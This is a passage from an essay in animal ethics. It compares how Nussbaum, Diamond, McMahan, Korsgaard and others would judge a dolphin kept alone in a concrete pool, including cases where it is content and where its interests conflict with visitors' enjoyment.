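The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees with Korsgaard that each animal has its own way of living well, but she doesn't rely on Kant to explain why that matters. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she extends to other species an approach she had developed for people. She judges how well someone's life is going by what that person is actually able to do and be. Her list includes being healthy, using one's senses, having attachments, playing and having some control over one's surroundings. A society treats people unjustly if it leaves them without a decent minimum of these opportunities.

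Someone who knows dolphins well would have to fill in the details for a dolphin. To use its senses, it needs things worth hearing and finding, and to have attachments, it needs other dolphins to live with. Wanting these things wrongs nobody, and a person who wrongly keeps the dolphin from getting them does it an injustice, whether or not he hurts it physically.

Nussbaum criticises campaigners who defend animals on the grounds that animals are like us. The lawyer Steven Wise, for example, asked American courts to recognise chimpanzees and elephants as legal persons, and stressed humanlike abilities such as self-awareness. Nussbaum thinks this is the wrong test because it puts humans at the top and ranks other animals by how closely they resemble us. Dolphins rank fairly high, but mostly for the wrong reasons, because their sonar, which no human can match, doesn't count towards their rank.

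She approves of a 2016 US appeals court decision on the navy's use of low-frequency sonar. The court held that officials hadn't done enough to protect whales and other marine mammals from the noise. It took seriously that the sonar could disturb the animals' feeding, travelling and communication without injuring them. The same reasoning applies to the concrete pool. Keepers in England and Wales already have a similar duty under section 9 of the Animal Welfare Act 2006, because the needs they must provide for include any need an animal has to live with others of its kind.

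Humans decide which parts of a dolphin's life belong on the list, so human values are involved, but that doesn't make likeness to humans the test. Someone has to choose, because not everything that dolphins naturally do is worth protecting. Males sometimes kill calves, and nobody would call a pool cruel for preventing that. Nussbaum accepts that we have to evaluate an animal's way of life and not merely record it. She has written about a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope to attack instead of live prey, so that it could use its strength without killing anything. We can choose between the ball and a gazelle by asking what the tiger and the gazelle each stand to lose.

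What is good for a species may also not be good for every member of it. A bottlenose dolphin called Fungie spent most of his time from 1983 to 2020 around the mouth of Dingle harbour in Ireland, without a group, and often swam up to boats and people. He could have left. If he preferred to live this way, catching him and putting him with other dolphins for his own good would have been a mistake. Nussbaum wants each animal to have the opportunity to live as its kind does, so she could agree. The dolphin in the pool has no such opportunity, so its owner can't claim that it chose to be alone.

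### Fellow creatures

Nagel, Korsgaard and Nussbaum all start from something about the dolphin: it can suffer, it has a good, or it strives to live in a certain way. Diamond argues in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) that this is the wrong place to start. She was a vegetarian and thought that doubting whether animals feel pain is usually as out of place as doubting whether people do. But she thought Singer's arguments missed what is important in our relations with both animals and people.

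Diamond's main example is that we don't eat our dead. The flesh of someone killed in a car accident might be good meat, and eating it wouldn't hurt him, but people still don't do it except in desperate need or in special rituals. Concern for his interests can't explain this, since he no longer has any. His family's distress can't explain it either, because they would be distressed by *what it is* to eat a person. Diamond says a human being is not something to eat. A vegetarian who cares only about suffering should have no objection to eating a lamb that has just been killed by a car.

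Diamond thinks we learn what a human being is by growing up with certain practices. We give babies names rather than numbers, hold funerals for them even if they lived only two days, and eat meals where people sit around the table and animals are on the plates. She thinks research on dolphins could show only that the differences between humans and animals are less sharp than we thought, not reveal *the* difference between them.

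People let a pet into the house, name it and talk to it. Diamond says that this gives the pet part of the character of a person, and that people who ate their pets wouldn't have pets in the same sense. She also calls animals "fellow creatures". *Fish as fellow creatures* (Winther and Myskja, 2023) quotes her explanation that a fellow creature shares a certain situation with us, that it too will die, and that we may seek its company. When we see an animal this way, we extend to it ideas such as pity and justice that come from our life with other people.

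Dolphin parks usually name their dolphins, print the names on posters, and invite visitors to meet them. Diamond could say that the owner treats the dolphin as company when he sells tickets and as equipment when he designs its pool. On her view, the pool is cruel because it is no way to treat a creature that people have come to visit. To see that, a person has to pay attention to this dolphin and its life, but doesn't first have to establish how clever it is or how much it suffers.

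In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends the opposing view, moral individualism. On this view, how we should treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on its species or its part in human life. McMahan asks what people share with a fellow creature. If the answer is that both can suffer and have lives to lead, Diamond is relying on capacities after all. If it is only that people happen to care, the animal's moral standing depends on human imagination. He also points out that practices vary, since some peoples have eaten their dead to honour them and some families hold funerals for hamsters.

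Our practices may themselves be wrong. Diamond noticed that her approach might seem to justify slavery, since people in a slave society also learn from its customs what a slave is. She denied that it works quite that way, and said she wasn't trying to justify any practice at this point. Winther and Myskja answer that people revise such concepts all the time. They report that workers on Norwegian fish farms often speak of the fish as biomass and count deaths in tonnes. Someone who watches the fish closely, perhaps after reading research on how they behave, may no longer be able to think of them that way.

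This is a good description of how people change their minds. It doesn't fully answer McMahan, because someone might also look closely at a carrot and begin to think of it as a fellow creature, and we would tell him he was mistaken. The obvious reason is that a carrot feels nothing. Diamond can accept that feeling matters, since she denies only that it is the foundation of everything else. But feeling seems to be at least a condition for being a fellow creature, which explains why the research on fish helps people see fish differently.

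### Where the answers part

All five philosophers could condemn the pool, and they would want much the same changes. The owner should give the dolphin companions, more room and something to listen to, or move it to a netted bay. None of them would accept its good health as a sufficient defence, and none needs to think the dolphin is like a human or imagine what its sonar is like. Most would say that keeping a lobster alone in the tank was no great harm, since lobsters spend much of their lives alone in their shelters. A visitor who pitied the lobster for being lonely would be assuming that it needs company as people and dolphins do.

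They disagree more when the dolphin's interests conflict with those of people. Suppose half a million visitors a year each get ten minutes' mild enjoyment from the pool. Singer would add up their pleasures, which might come to a large total, and compare them with the dolphin's misery. To do that, he would need something like an estimate of the dolphin's welfare range. Nagel also thinks that pleasures count from everyone's point of view, but not that adding them up always decides what someone should do. Williams would allow the visitors to matter more to us because they are human, though he doesn't say how much more. Korsgaard argues that we can't add up goods across different creatures, because every good is good for some particular creature. Since no single creature enjoys all half a million visits, no visitor gains anything comparable to what the dolphin loses.

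This protects the dolphin well, but it makes other choices hard. If a rescue team can save either one stranded dolphin or twenty, most people think it should save the twenty, and Korsgaard can't justify this by saying that twenty lives contain more good. In emergencies her view is closer to Williams's than one might expect. Nagel reports in The New York Review of Books that she considers whether we might be justified in putting our own species first if rats were spreading plague.

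The disagreement is sharpest if the dolphin is content. Suppose it was born in the pool and has never met another dolphin, every test correctly shows it to be calm, and it swims straight back when its keepers open a gate to the sea. Nagel's argument about pain then gives nobody a reason to object. Korsgaard and Nussbaum could still say that the owner has deprived it of a good life for a dolphin, much as parents would wrong a child by raising her never to want a friend. Diamond could still find something pitiable in the dolphin's situation. For Williams, the answer would depend on what humane people thought once they understood the case.

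But "cruel" is probably no longer the right word. If the dolphin doesn't suffer, nobody is being cruel to it in the sense that requires a suffering victim, even if the owner is greedy and keeping it in the pool is unjust. Someone who agrees with Nussbaum can accept this and say that cruelty isn't the only way to wrong an animal. The owner could then answer the charge of cruelty, but he would still have to justify keeping a dolphin like that.
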